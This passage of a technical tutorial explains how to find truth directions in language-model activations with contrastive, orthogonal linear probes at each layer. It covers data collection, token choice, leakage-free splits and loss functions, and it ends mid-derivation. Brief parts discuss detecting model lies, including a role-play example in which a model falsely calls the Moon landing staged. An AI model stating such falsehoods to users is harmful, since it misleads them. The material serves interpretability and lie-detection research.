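# Finding truth directions in language models with contrastive, orthogonal linear probes at each layer

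## What the method does and where it came from

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, computes with them, and turns the result back into text. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks, have found that they can often tell true statements from false ones using these numbers alone. One way is to search for a truth direction, a line through the space of these numbers along which true statements tend to lie towards one end and false statements towards the other.

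A contrastive, orthogonal version of this search works with linear probes, which are very simple classifiers. The researcher trains several of them at every layer of the model, with a training objective that compares examples with one another, and keeps the probes at each layer at right angles so that they do not all find the same line. The weights of each probe then serve as a candidate truth direction. The closest published recipe is SPACE, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Two Birds with One Stone*, built to reduce false and off-topic output. (The paper has also circulated under the title *One SPACE to Rule Them All*.)

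The method is appealing partly because a model can give a wrong answer even when its internal state contains the information needed to get it right. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel et al., 2023) found that a probe on one model's internal state was about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own written answers. A tool that reads the internal state could, in principle, catch some of those errors.

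### Layers, heads and the residual stream

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector of d numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this as a running sum. For each token there is one vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in. If h_ℓ is the residual stream of a token after layer ℓ, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

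$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}.$$

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. The attention part consists of attention heads, which run in parallel and move information from one token's vector to another's. Each head produces a small vector, which an output matrix converts to the full d coordinates before the model adds it to the stream. Because heads can bring information forward from earlier tokens, the vector at the end of a sentence can reflect the whole sentence. This is why *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) and several earlier studies probe the final token.

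For example, Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, 32 attention heads in each layer and d = 4,096 (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). A ten-token sentence therefore produces 320 residual-stream vectors, ten after each layer. A researcher who keeps only the last token has 32 vectors per sentence, one for each layer. A researcher who works with heads instead has 1,024 vectors per token, each with 128 numbers. An activation is any of these vectors, the numbers that a model computes for one token at one point in the network.

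The method looks for directions rather than a single coordinate that means "true" because no individual coordinate of the residual stream has special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the entire residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the model would behave exactly as before. A direction combines all 4,096 coordinates in fixed proportions, and it still carries the same information when it is rotated with the stream.

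### Probes, weights and directions

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. Each layer gets its own probe, which is trained while the model stays frozen.

A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of an activation h by a weight and adds up the products. The list of weights is the vector w, and the score is the inner product of w and h, often with a constant b added to set the threshold between "true" and "false":

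$$s(h) = \langle w, h \rangle + b.$$

In a toy model with two coordinates, a probe with w = (3, 4) and b = 0 gives the activation (2, 1) a score of 3·2 + 4·1 = 10. Dividing w by its length, 5, gives the probe's direction, (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Doubling w would double every score and make the probe look more confident, but it would not change the direction. Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when they are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

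The usual metric for a probe is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose two true statements score 3 and 1, and two false ones score 2 and 0. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold b, which is convenient when scores shift up or down between datasets.

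A high AUROC shows that a weighted sum can easily pick out the label at the probed layer. It doesn't show whether the model's later layers use the same direction, although the name "truth direction" may suggest that they do. Alain and Bengio noted that an image network cannot gain information about its input as the input passes through the layers, yet their probes did better in deeper layers because the information was in a more usable format. They compared a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as raw computer code. Both contain the lion, but a person in a hurry can use only the photograph. In a language model, the vector at one token can also gain information from other tokens through attention heads, so format may not be the only thing that changes with depth.

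Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer one possible reason why a system trained to predict the next word might develop a truth direction. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements in the training text, and false statements near false ones, then tracking whether the text so far has been accurate helps to predict what comes next. They reproduced the effect in a one-layer toy model and found a matching pattern in pretrained language models. Truth directions may also arise in other ways.

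### What "true" means here

For a probe, a true statement is one that the dataset labels true, so any claim that the probe detects truth in another sense needs a separate argument.

Papers on truth probes also differ in what they label true or false, so their probes are trained for different tasks. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, use only plain factual sentences, such as the false statement "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They explicitly exclude whether an answer to a question is correct and whether a model has followed its instructions, as it does when it is told to answer wrongly and places Paris in Egypt. Li and colleagues use TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They split its lists of right and wrong answers into 5,918 question-and-answer pairs, each labelled true or false, and stress that this captures only one aspect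 of truth-telling, the avoidance of popular errors.

A label also differs from a belief. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs, so researchers who need the concept tend to pick a working definition. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) define a model's default belief as the position its ordinary assistant persona states consistently when it has no incentive to lie. They check this by sampling five answers to each question.

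In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) distinguish honesty, which is whether a system accurately reports its beliefs, from truthfulness, which is whether the report is correct. A system with a mistaken belief can be honest and wrong, or it can lie and happen to be right.

An example from von Klinski and colleagues shows how these differ. They instruct a model to play a staunch conspiracy theorist and ask whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged. The model replies that the government filmed it on a Hollywood set. That reply is labeled "false". The model's default belief is that the landing was real, so by their definition the reply is also a lie. One could fairly object that the model is only acting, since the prompt asked it to play a character who does hold this view. Von Klinski and colleagues chose the stricter definition for safety reasons,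 because the user reads the same falsehood whether or not the model is acting.

Simple facts make it hard to tell what a truth probe has learned, because several properties coincide. "Paris is in France" is labeled "true", matches the model's default belief, is widely believed and is likely to appear in print. A probe could track any of these properties and score equally well. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their data cannot separate truth from what is commonly believed, and *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may follow coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

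### Three uses of "contrastive"

"Contrastive" can describe a kind of data, a kind of training objective or a way of steering models, and papers often use the word without specifying which.

A contrast pair is two inputs that match except that one is true and the other is false. Burns, Ye and colleagues build these pairs from yes-no questions in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They answer "Are cats mammals?" once with "Yes" and once with "No", and record the model's activations for both versions. The topic and the wording of the question are the same in both, so those features largely cancel when one compares the activations. The versions also differ in whether they end in "Yes" or "No". To remove this difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from the activation of each one, and do the same for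 the "No" versions.

A loss is the number that training minimizes. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for probes, is computed on each statement separately. A contrastive loss compares two or more examples, and it is low when examples with the same label lie close together and examples with different labels lie far apart. The examples need not be contrast pairs; a sentence about Denver and a sentence about Spanish vocabulary will do if both have labels. Burns and colleagues train on contrast pairs, but their loss is not contrastive. It is low when the probabilities for the two halves of a pair add up to one and the probe is confident about them. It does not use truth labels, so it cannot draw same-label examples together.

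Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition, a steering technique, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). They make each pair of prompts from one multiple-choice question, appending the letter of the answer that shows some behaviour to one copy and the letter of the opposite answer to the other. They take the difference between the two activations at the letter's position and average it over many pairs. While the model writes, they add a multiple of this mean difference to the residual stream at every token after the user's prompt. Building the vector requires only ordinary runs of the model, with no probe and no loss to minimise. The method is called contrastive because it uses paired data.

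Researchers use the word "contrastive" loosely. Marks and Tegmark's survey of earlier work lists contrastive activation addition among "contrastive" techniques and the method of Burns and colleagues as "unsupervised", although both start from contrast pairs. In the search for orthogonal truth directions, "contrastive" refers to the loss. Contrast pairs are the natural data for this loss, and the method uses steering only at the end, as a test.

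### From Contrast-Consistent Search to SPACE

This line of work began in 2022 with Contrast-Consistent Search, in which Burns and colleagues found, without truth labels, a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. In 2023, Li and colleagues returned to labelled data with Inference-Time Intervention. They trained one probe for each attention head and found that a second probe, orthogonal to the first, still did better than chance. *Truth Forest* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024; first released in December 2023) extended this to a group of mutually orthogonal probes for each head. In 2025, SPACE kept the orthogonal groups but replaced cross-entropy with a contrastive loss. It applied these probes to two kinds of error together: contradicting known facts, and straying from the user's request or the context.

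Since Inference-Time Intervention, these methods have trained their probes on attention heads. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) has the closest method that uses the residual stream. It trains linear classifiers at each layer and makes their directions orthogonal by subtracting from each one its overlap with the previous ones. However, these directions represent different concepts, such as toxicity and truthfulness, rather than several probes for truth. Training contrastive, orthogonal truth probes on the residual stream therefore means combining parts of different papers' methods, and results for heads may not carry over. In Llama-3.1-8B, a head has 128 dimensions and the residual stream has 4,096, which gives extra probes far more ways to separate the training examples by chance.

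### The procedure

For the residual stream, the work goes in this order:

1. Run labelled true and false statements through the frozen model, in contrast pairs where possible, and save one activation per statement at every layer.
2. At each layer, train a linear probe on those activations with a contrastive loss.
3. Scale the probe weights to length 1 and choose the sign so that true statements score higher. The result is a candidate truth direction.
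4. Train further probes at the same layer under an orthogonality constraint, a rule or penalty that keeps their weight vectors at right angles.
5. Compare layers by AUROC on statements that played no part in training.
6. Try the probes on data in which truth no longer goes along with likelihood, compliance or popular belief.
7. Add the direction to the activations while the model runs, and see whether its answers change.

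## Collecting true and false activations at every layer

A truth probe learns whatever best separates the two sets of activations it trains on, and that may not be truth. Saving the activations takes little code, but it is harder to choose true and false inputs that differ as little as possible in anything except truth.

### Choosing the statements

The simplest datasets consist of short factual sentences built from templates. Marks and Tegmark use patterns such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". They use only facts that their models have very probably learned, since an activation cannot reflect a fact that the model never learned. They also negate the sentences with "not" and join pairs with "and" or "or".

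The negated versions help to separate truth from likelihood. Truth correlates at 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the plain city sentences, but at −0.63 for the negated ones. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model ranks "France" as the most probable country, which makes the sentence false. A probe that had learned only likelihood would therefore do well on the plain sentences and badly on the negated ones. Joining two facts with "and" makes the task harder in a different way, because a probe can no longer succeed by using only the last fact.

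The other common format joins a question to a true or false answer. TruthfulQA averages 3.2 true and 4.1 false answers per question, which gives Li and colleagues 5,918 labelled question-answer pairs. For a contrastive loss, one true and one false answer per question is convenient. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) calls this a paired-label protocol. For each TruthfulQA question, Aiersilan takes the standard correct answer and one randomly chosen incorrect answer, joins each to the question, runs the model once on each text and saves the activations. Both texts contain the same question, so the question cannot reveal the label, and the two classes are almost equal in size.

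Aiersilan applied the protocol to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4-bit weights, on four datasets of up to 400 items each. Linear probes at the best layer reached AUROCs between 0.904 and 1.000. Methods that sample several answers from the model and measure how much they disagree never scored above 0.541. Aiersilan explains that this comparison favours the probes, because the sampling methods are given only the question and not which of the two supplied answers is being tested. The high scores are also for answers the model did not write, so the probes may still miss the model's own mistakes.

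The alternative is to let the model answer and label what it writes. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) did this with questions in English, Hindi and a mixture of the two, and counted an answer as faithful if its word overlap (F1) with the reference answer was at least 0.5. This is closer to how people would use a detector, but the researcher no longer controls the balance of labels. Mistral-7B gave faithful answers to fewer than 1% of the Hindi questions, which leaves very few positive examples to learn from.

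### Adding a prompt

SPACE puts an instruction before every question and answer. Wang and colleagues write that it prompts the model to extract the precise answer tokens, which should focus the activations on the relevant content. They do not give the instruction's wording, so anyone repeating the method has to write their own. Truth Forest uses no such prefix. Chen and colleagues collect activations from the formatted question and answer alone, although they show the model six example questions and answers when it generates text.

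No prompt is clearly best, but the prompt must be identical for true and false inputs, and its format must suit the model. Singh found that chat models given plain text rather than their usual chat format continued the text instead of answering. Labelling those outputs as hallucinations would have inflated the error rate.

A smaller formatting mistake, duplicating the start-of-text token, can also ruin a probe. Chat templates often insert this token, and some code then adds a second one. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), a probing case study, a probe on Mistral-7B scored an AUROC of 0.534 with the duplicated token, which is close to chance. Removing the duplicate changed both the score and the choice of layer. Printing the token list for a few inputs before running thousands can catch this mistake.

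### Choosing which token to read

Researchers usually collect activations at the last token, which for factual sentences is often the final full stop. Marks and Tegmark tested this choice with two prompts, one ending with the false claim that Chicago is in Canada and the other with the true claim that Toronto is. They copied one residual-stream vector at a time from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and measured how far the model moved towards answering "TRUE". Copying the vectors at the end of the sentence, including its full stop, had a clear effect. When they collected activations at the last word instead of the full stop, the largest differences between activations sometimes reflected the word itself. For example, sentences ending in "China" formed a cluster whether they were true or false.

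Ending every sentence with a full stop also provides a simple check on the code. In Llama models, the vector that enters the first layer depends only on the token's identity, so at the full stop it is the same for every sentence. A probe on that vector must score 0.5, and a higher score means there is a mistake in the code. If answers end in different words, a probe at this point can beat 0.5 by learning which words tend to end true answers.

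In a long answer, the last token may come well after the part that makes the answer true or false, such as "Canberra" in "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which lies inland". *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) uses a separate algorithm to find this part, the exact answer, and reads up to four positions: the token before it, its first and last tokens, and the token after it. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) compares the token before the exact answer, the last token of the exact answer and the final token of the text.

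Singh compared probing at the last token of the answer with probing at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts generating. For all three models, and for probes trained on either English or Hindi, the last answer token gave a higher AUROC on the mixed-language questions. The highest score was 0.991, for the Hindi-trained probe on Mistral-7B, compared with 0.939 at the last prompt token. Probing before the answer makes sense only when the model generates the answer itself. If a contrast pair shares a question, the activations before the answer are identical and no probe can separate them, because activations in these models don't depend on later tokens.

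Chen and colleagues go further and vary the position at random. They argue that a model writing an answer has to get it right before reaching the end, so activations from complete answers may be a poor guide to what happens during writing. Their procedure, Random Peek, works as follows for each labelled question and answer:

1. Draw a cut-off z at random, with every position in the answer equally likely.
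2. Keep the question and the first z tokens of the answer, and discard the rest.
3. Run the model on this shortened text.
4. Save the activation of every attention head in every layer at the last remaining token.
5. Store each activation with the label of the complete answer.

To see whether the choice of token changes which heads look useful, Chen and colleagues ranked the heads of LLaMA-7B by probe accuracy, once with Random Peek and once with the last token. The two rankings shared 19 of their top 48 heads (39.58%) and 52 of their top 96 (54.17%). Two random sets of 48 from the model's 1,024 heads would share about two, so the rankings agree far more than expected by chance, but the token position still affects which heads rank highest. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since heads with nearly equal accuracy can swap places.

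Random Peek can label an activation "false" before anything false has appeared in the text, which using the last token avoids. If the full answer is "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and the cut falls after "The capital", the stored activation is still labelled "false". Such examples add noise to the training data and encourage the probe to use early hints about how the answer will end. Chen and colleagues accept this because they want to steer the model while it writes, and their steered models did give more truthful answers with Random Peek. A probe that only has to judge finished sentences is better trained on activations from the final full stop.

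### Saving and scaling the activations

Aiersilan saves L + 1 vectors per text for a model with L layers: the vector that enters the first layer and the output of each layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, this makes 33 vectors of 4,096 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, 2,000 statements need

$$2{,}000 \times 33 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 0.54 \text{ GB}.$$

This fits easily in a laptop's memory, so the researcher can run the model once and train as many probes as they like. If each statement has 20 tokens, saving activations at every token would take 20 times as much space, about 11 GB. Saving every attention head's output at one token takes about the same space as saving the residual stream, because 1,024 heads with 128 numbers each make 131,072 numbers per statement.

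Papers read head activations at different points in the model, so anyone who works with heads needs to check which point was used. Li and colleagues read each head's vector before the output matrix mixes it with the others. The formula in SPACE instead takes the residual stream just after the attention output is added to it and cuts that vector into one piece per head. Wang and colleagues call these pieces head activations, but the output matrix has already mixed the heads, so one piece does not correspond to the output of one head.

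The next step is to put the coordinates on a common scale. For each layer, the researcher computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every coordinate j over the training statements, and then replaces each activation h by

$$\tilde{h}_j = \frac{h_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}.$$

Centring subtracts each coordinate's mean over the training data, and standardising also divides by its standard deviation. If a coordinate has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2, standardising turns a value of 15 into 1.5. Singh found that probes trained extremely slowly without scaling. Centring matters even more for a contrastive loss that uses inner products, because a large shared mean can make all activations look alike.

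The test activations must be standardised with the means and standard deviations from the training data. Otherwise a statement's score would depend on which other statements are in the test set. If 90% of them were true, the test mean would lie close to the true statements, and subtracting it would leave them close to zero. Marks and Tegmark centre each dataset separately, which removes whatever its sentences have in common, such as being about cities. But a probe then needs a batch of sentences from each new dataset before it can score any of them.

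### Splitting by fact

A probe's score means little if the test statements are close copies of the training statements. The researcher has to split the data by question or fact, so that all versions of one fact are in the same set. With city sentences, this means dividing the cities before writing the negated and conjoined versions. A sentence that joins a training city to a test city would put a fact from one set into the other.

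Random splits often break this rule. Li and colleagues describe randomly splitting their question-and-answer pairs 4:1 for training and checking the probes. If a question has seven answers and each goes into training with probability 0.8, the chance that the question ends up on both sides is 1 − 0.8⁷ − 0.2⁷, or about 79%. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) found that, in data with ten answers per question, splitting by answer instead of by question put 92.6% to 95.7% of the questions classed as "known" on both sides.

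How the data is split can change the score a lot. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested a nonlinear probe modelled on Aiersilan's, using a dataset with several questions about each scientist. On Llama, the probe's AUROC was 0.904 with a random split and 0.765 when all questions about one person were kept on the same side of the split. On Mistral, it fell from 0.867 to 0.681. Another detection method in the comparison lost only 0.009 on Llama, so the size of the drop depends on how readily a method memorises its examples.

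Aiersilan's study balances the classes when splitting the data but does not keep each pair or fact within one split. Its synthetic dataset has 400 items but draws on 78 facts, with one true and one false item for each, which makes only 156 different items. The rest must be repeats or extra versions, and a random split will put copies or versions of many items in both the training and test sets. The AUROC of 1.00 on this dataset is therefore weak evidence of how well the probe works on facts outside its training data.

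Leakage can also push a score down. In the case study with the duplicated start token, the two inputs in each pair were nearly identical but had opposite labels. A random split often put one in the training set and the other in the test set, where the probe gave it the label of its near-copy. Accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, far below chance, and rose to 0.56 with a grouped split, which keeps pairs together. Sometimes the choice of split makes no difference, but finding out requires running the grouped split. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) compared random and grouped splits for five models on a task of spotting errors in worked problems, and the AUROCs agreed to within 0.003.

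The method also needs a validation set, separate from the training and test sets, because choosing the best layer on the test set would inflate that layer's score. Chen and colleagues keep half of TruthfulQA for testing and split the rest 4:1 into a training set and a validation set, using the validation set to choose heads. They then swap the halves and repeat the process.

### When the text gives the answer away

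Even a careful split does not help if true and false answers also differ in length or style. Length is a common clue. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers tend to be longer, and that length alone often detects them as well as more sophisticated methods do. In the medical benchmark MedHallu, the true answers come from published research and a language model wrote the false ones, so a probe can succeed by recognising the model's style.

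*Judging by the Cover* (2026) tested how well such clues separate true answers from false ones by training a simple classifier on six surface features of the text. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.715 on TruthfulQA, 0.821 on MedHallu and 0.973 on the question-answering part of HaluEval, whose false answers also come from a language model. Word count alone reached 0.710 on MedHallu, so length explains only part of the result there.

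*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) is the broadest test of detectors against such clues. It ran 22 detection methods on Llama-3.3-70B and a few of them on 11 other models, using six datasets. It reports that the prompts in four of the datasets contain both a correct and a hallucinated answer. Its control is a score based only on the similarity of the answers' wording, with no access to the model. The table compares the control's AUROC on Llama-3.3-70B with those of two supervised probes: SAPLMA, which reads the last token at one layer, and the paper's own DRIFT, which uses the differences between four upper layers.

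| Dataset | Text-only control | SAPLMA | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| MedHallu | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Legal | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| HaluBench | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| RAGTruth | none | 0.46 | 0.47 |

When Hussain and Kantarcioglu repeated the HaluEval test with answers the model wrote freely, DRIFT's score fell from 0.96 to 0.62. On TruthfulQA, the better probe scored just 0.06 higher than the text-only control.

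The exact numbers need some caution because the control's formula compares the false answer with the reference answer, which a real detector would not have. The paper also reports the control's HaluBench score as about 0.50 in one place and 0.77 in its results table. Its text gives a range of 0.43 to 0.57 for every method on RAGTruth, but the same table includes a 0.78 and a 0.39. The six surface features in *Judging by the Cover* do about as well on HaluEval and TruthfulQA, which independently supports the main finding. HaluBench may also be a flawed test, since a classifier given only the words of the answer reached 0.842 on the unfiltered version in *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026).

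These choices can matter more than the type of probe. On TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1-8B, Aiersilan reports 0.914 for a linear probe on the last token, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu report 0.656 for the same type of probe. The studies differ in their prompts, sample sizes and ways of choosing a layer, so the gap can't be attributed to any one choice.

The most useful precaution is to train a classifier on the text alone, with the same split, and report its score next to the probe's. Aiersilan's probes reach 0.998 on HaluEval, but six surface features already give 0.973.

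## Training a probe with a contrastive loss

After saving and scaling the activations, the researcher chooses a loss. The main options all train a weight vector w at each layer but differ in which examples they compare.

Logistic regression, the usual baseline, takes the probe's score for one statement, z + b, where z = ⟨w, h⟩ is the projection, and turns it into a probability with the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With y = 1 for a true statement and y = 0 for a false one, the loss is the cross-entropy

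$$L = -\big[\,y \log \sigma(z+b) + (1-y)\log(1-\sigma(z+b))\,\big].$$

If z + b is 1.2, the loss is 0.26 for a true statement and 1.46 for a false one. In a typical setup, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* subtracts the mean activation, leaves out b, and trains for 1,000 steps using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1.

### SPACE's pairwise loss

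SPACE takes two statements at a time and multiplies their projections. For a single linear probe, the loss for statements i and j is

$$L_{ij} = -\big[\,y_{ij} \log \sigma(z_i z_j) + (1-y_{ij})\log(1-\sigma(z_i z_j))\,\big].$$

The product is positive when both projections have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs. Wang and colleagues do not explicitly define the pair label y_ij, but presumably it is 1 when the two statements have the same truth label and 0 when they differ. If y_ij were instead the truth label of the first statement, a true-false pair would push the product up or down depending on which statement came first.

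Suppose a probe projects two true statements to +1.2 and +0.4 and a false one to −0.8. The table shows the loss for each pair and what happens if every projection rises by 5.

| Pair | Product | Loss | Product after adding 5 | Loss after adding 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.2 and +0.4 (same label) | 0.48 | 0.48 | 33.48 | about 0 |
| +1.2 and −0.8 (different labels) | −0.96 | 0.32 | 26.04 | 26.04 |
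| +0.4 and −0.8 (different labels) | −0.32 | 0.55 | 22.68 | 22.68 |

Adding 5 leaves the ranking of the statements unchanged, so the AUROC is the same. But the loss for the second pair rises from 0.32 to about 26, because all the projections are now positive and every pair looks like a match. Logistic regression can offset this shift by adjusting b, but the pairwise loss has no constant term. The activations must therefore be centred before training by subtracting their mean over all the training statements, both true and false.

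The pairwise loss also does not determine which end of the direction is "true", because replacing w with −w flips the signs of both z_i and z_j and leaves their product unchanged. The wrong sign turns an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1, so the researcher has to fix the sign afterwards with labelled examples, for instance by choosing the one that gives true training statements the higher average projection.

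Because of this symmetry, training can't start from w = 0, where every projection is zero and the loss has no slope in any direction. The weights need small random starting values instead. The loss also has at least two equally good solutions, w and −w, so comparing several starts is worthwhile. Logistic regression can start from w = 0 and doesn't have these paired solutions.

The choice of pairs matters as much as the formula. SPACE's data consist of a right and a wrong answer to each question. If the probe were trained only on these pairs, every pair would have different labels, and the loss would be low whenever the two answers to a question landed on opposite sides of zero. A probe that put the right answer on the positive side for one question and on the negative side for the next would do as well as a consistent one. Including pairs of true statements from different questions, and pairs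 of false ones, prevents this. With 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements, there are 999,000 same-label pairs and 1,000,000 different-label pairs, though they contain no more information than the 2,000 statements themselves.

### Losses on the difference within a pair

If the data come in contrast pairs, a simpler contrastive loss subtracts one activation from the other:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\langle w,\; h_{\text{true}} - h_{\text{false}}\rangle\big).$$

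This loss is logistic regression on the difference between the two activations, without a constant term. Subtraction removes anything the activations share. If h_true = c + t and h_false = c + f, where c comes from their shared question, the difference is t − f, so c doesn't affect training. In the example above, the projections +1.2 and −0.8 differ by 2.0, which gives a loss of 0.13. Adding 5 to both projections leaves the difference and the loss unchanged. Reversing w raises the loss to 2.13, so here the labels determine the sign of w during training.

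The difference loss has the drawback of comparing answers only within a question. Suppose the right and wrong answers score 5 and 3 for one question, and 1 and −1 for another. The probe ranks both pairs correctly, but the right answer to the second question scores below the wrong answer to the first, so the AUROC over all four answers is 0.75. The difference loss suits a probe that only chooses between answers to the same question. A probe that has to judge single statements needs comparisons across questions, which logistic regression and the full pairwise loss provide. The research group EleutherAI had this problem in its 2024 work on VINC-S, a related method. Its probes often performed well only when the group subtracted the score of one half of a pair from the score of the other.

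A margin loss ignores pairs that are already far enough apart:

$$L = \max\big(0,\; m - \langle w,\; h_{\text{true}} - h_{\text{false}}\rangle\big).$$

With a margin m of 1, a pair whose projections differ by 2.0 has zero loss, and a pair whose projections differ by 0.3 has a loss of 0.7. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that fall short of the margin, which helps when most pairs are easy but gives mislabelled pairs a lot of influence. The researcher also has to limit the length of w, because otherwise the probe can meet any margin by scaling up its weights.

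SPACE uses a different margin loss later, when it builds the steering directions. That loss compares an example's squared distance from a target direction with its squared distance from negative examples. Wang and colleagues write that it selects the hardest negative, the one closest to the example, but their formula takes the maximum distance, which selects the farthest. Suppose the squared distance to the target is 1, the negatives are at 2 and 9, and the margin is 3. The printed formula gives max(0, 1 − 9 + 3) = 0, so the loss provides no training signal for this example. Using the closest negative gives 1 − 2 + 3 = 2. Anyone reimplementing SPACE should probably use the minimum distance to the negatives instead.

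### Comparing many examples at once

The supervised contrastive loss compares each example with a whole batch. It first projects every activation onto k weight vectors and scales the resulting list of k numbers to length 1, giving a vector u. For example i, with P(i) the other examples that share its label, the loss is

$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(\langle u_i, u_p\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{a \neq i}\exp(\langle u_i, u_a\rangle/\tau)}.$$

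The fraction is large when example i is closer to its same-label partner p than to the rest of the batch. The temperature τ is a positive number chosen in advance. A small τ gives more weight to the nearest wrong-label examples.

This loss is poorly suited to finding a single truth direction. With k = 1, scaling to length 1 turns every projection into +1 or −1, so the gradient is zero and training can't improve the probe. With a larger k, rotating the k projections together leaves all the inner products unchanged, so the loss gives no reason to pick any one weight vector as the truth direction. The loss is better suited to finding a small set of coordinates in which true and false statements form separate clusters, and then training another classifier on those coordinates.

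### Contrast-Consistent Search: training without truth labels

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) is the main option when there are no truth labels. If p⁺ is the probe's probability that the "Yes" version of a question is true, and p⁻ the probability for the "No" version, the loss of Burns and colleagues is

$$L_{\text{CCS}} = \big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term, consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the second term, confidence, shrinks as the lower of the two probabilities approaches zero. With projections of +1.2 and −0.8 and no constant, the probabilities are 0.77 and 0.31. The consistency term is then 0.006 and the confidence term 0.096, for a total of 0.10. Outputting 0.5 for both gives a total of 0.25.

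CCS does not determine the sign of the direction either. If p⁺ and p⁻ add up to 1, reversing the probe swaps them and leaves the loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues therefore report the better of the two possible accuracies on each test set, so a reported accuracy cannot fall below 50%. In practice, using the probe requires a few labels or another way to tell which end of the direction corresponds to true statements.

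The method centres the "Yes" and "No" versions separately, which can remove the truth signal along with the effect of the wording. Suppose that truth moves an activation by +1 along some direction and falsehood moves it by −1. If "Yes" is the right answer to half the questions, the "Yes" versions average 0 along that direction, and centring leaves the truth signal intact. If "Yes" is right 90% of the time, they average 0.8, and subtracting this leaves the true ones at only +0.2. If "Yes" is always right, centring removes the signal entirely. This is one reason to expect trouble with unbalanced data, and *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that imbalance can make CCS fail. In labelled data in SPACE's format, one half of every pair is always true, so centring the two halves separately would delete the mean difference between true and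 false statements.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS and several other methods on deliberately difficult data. Some datasets had unbalanced training labels, some contained a feature more prominent than truth, and one mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. No method performed reliably well on any of these challenges. There is little reason to choose CCS when labels are available.

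### Why the weights keep growing

On many datasets, these losses have no minimum at any finite w. Once a probe orders every training pair correctly, making w longer always lowers the difference loss without changing the direction. A pair that differs by 2.0 has a loss of 0.13; doubling w increases the difference to 4.0 and reduces the loss to 0.02. The pairwise loss falls faster because doubling w multiplies each product by four. Logistic regression has the same problem when a probe can separate the training statements perfectly. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, note that the confidence term of CCS also reaches its minimum only at infinite projections.

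In the residual stream, with 4,096 coordinates and 2,000 training statements, a linear probe can almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. Perfect training accuracy is therefore not evidence that the probe has found a truth direction. A probe on an attention head with 128 coordinates can't separate 2,000 arbitrarily labeled statements, so weight growth is less of a problem there.

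Weight decay stops the growth by shrinking the weights a little at every step. An L2 penalty has much the same effect: it adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, where λ sets its strength, so that longer weights cost more. Either one also changes the direction of w. To see why, take centred data with equal numbers of true and false statements, and let δ be the mean difference, the average true activation minus the average false one. Starting from w = 0, the first step of logistic regression is exactly along δ. The same holds for the difference loss. For the pairwise loss, averaged over all pairs, small weights give approximately

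$$L \approx \log 2 - \tfrac{1}{8}\langle w, \delta\rangle^2,$$

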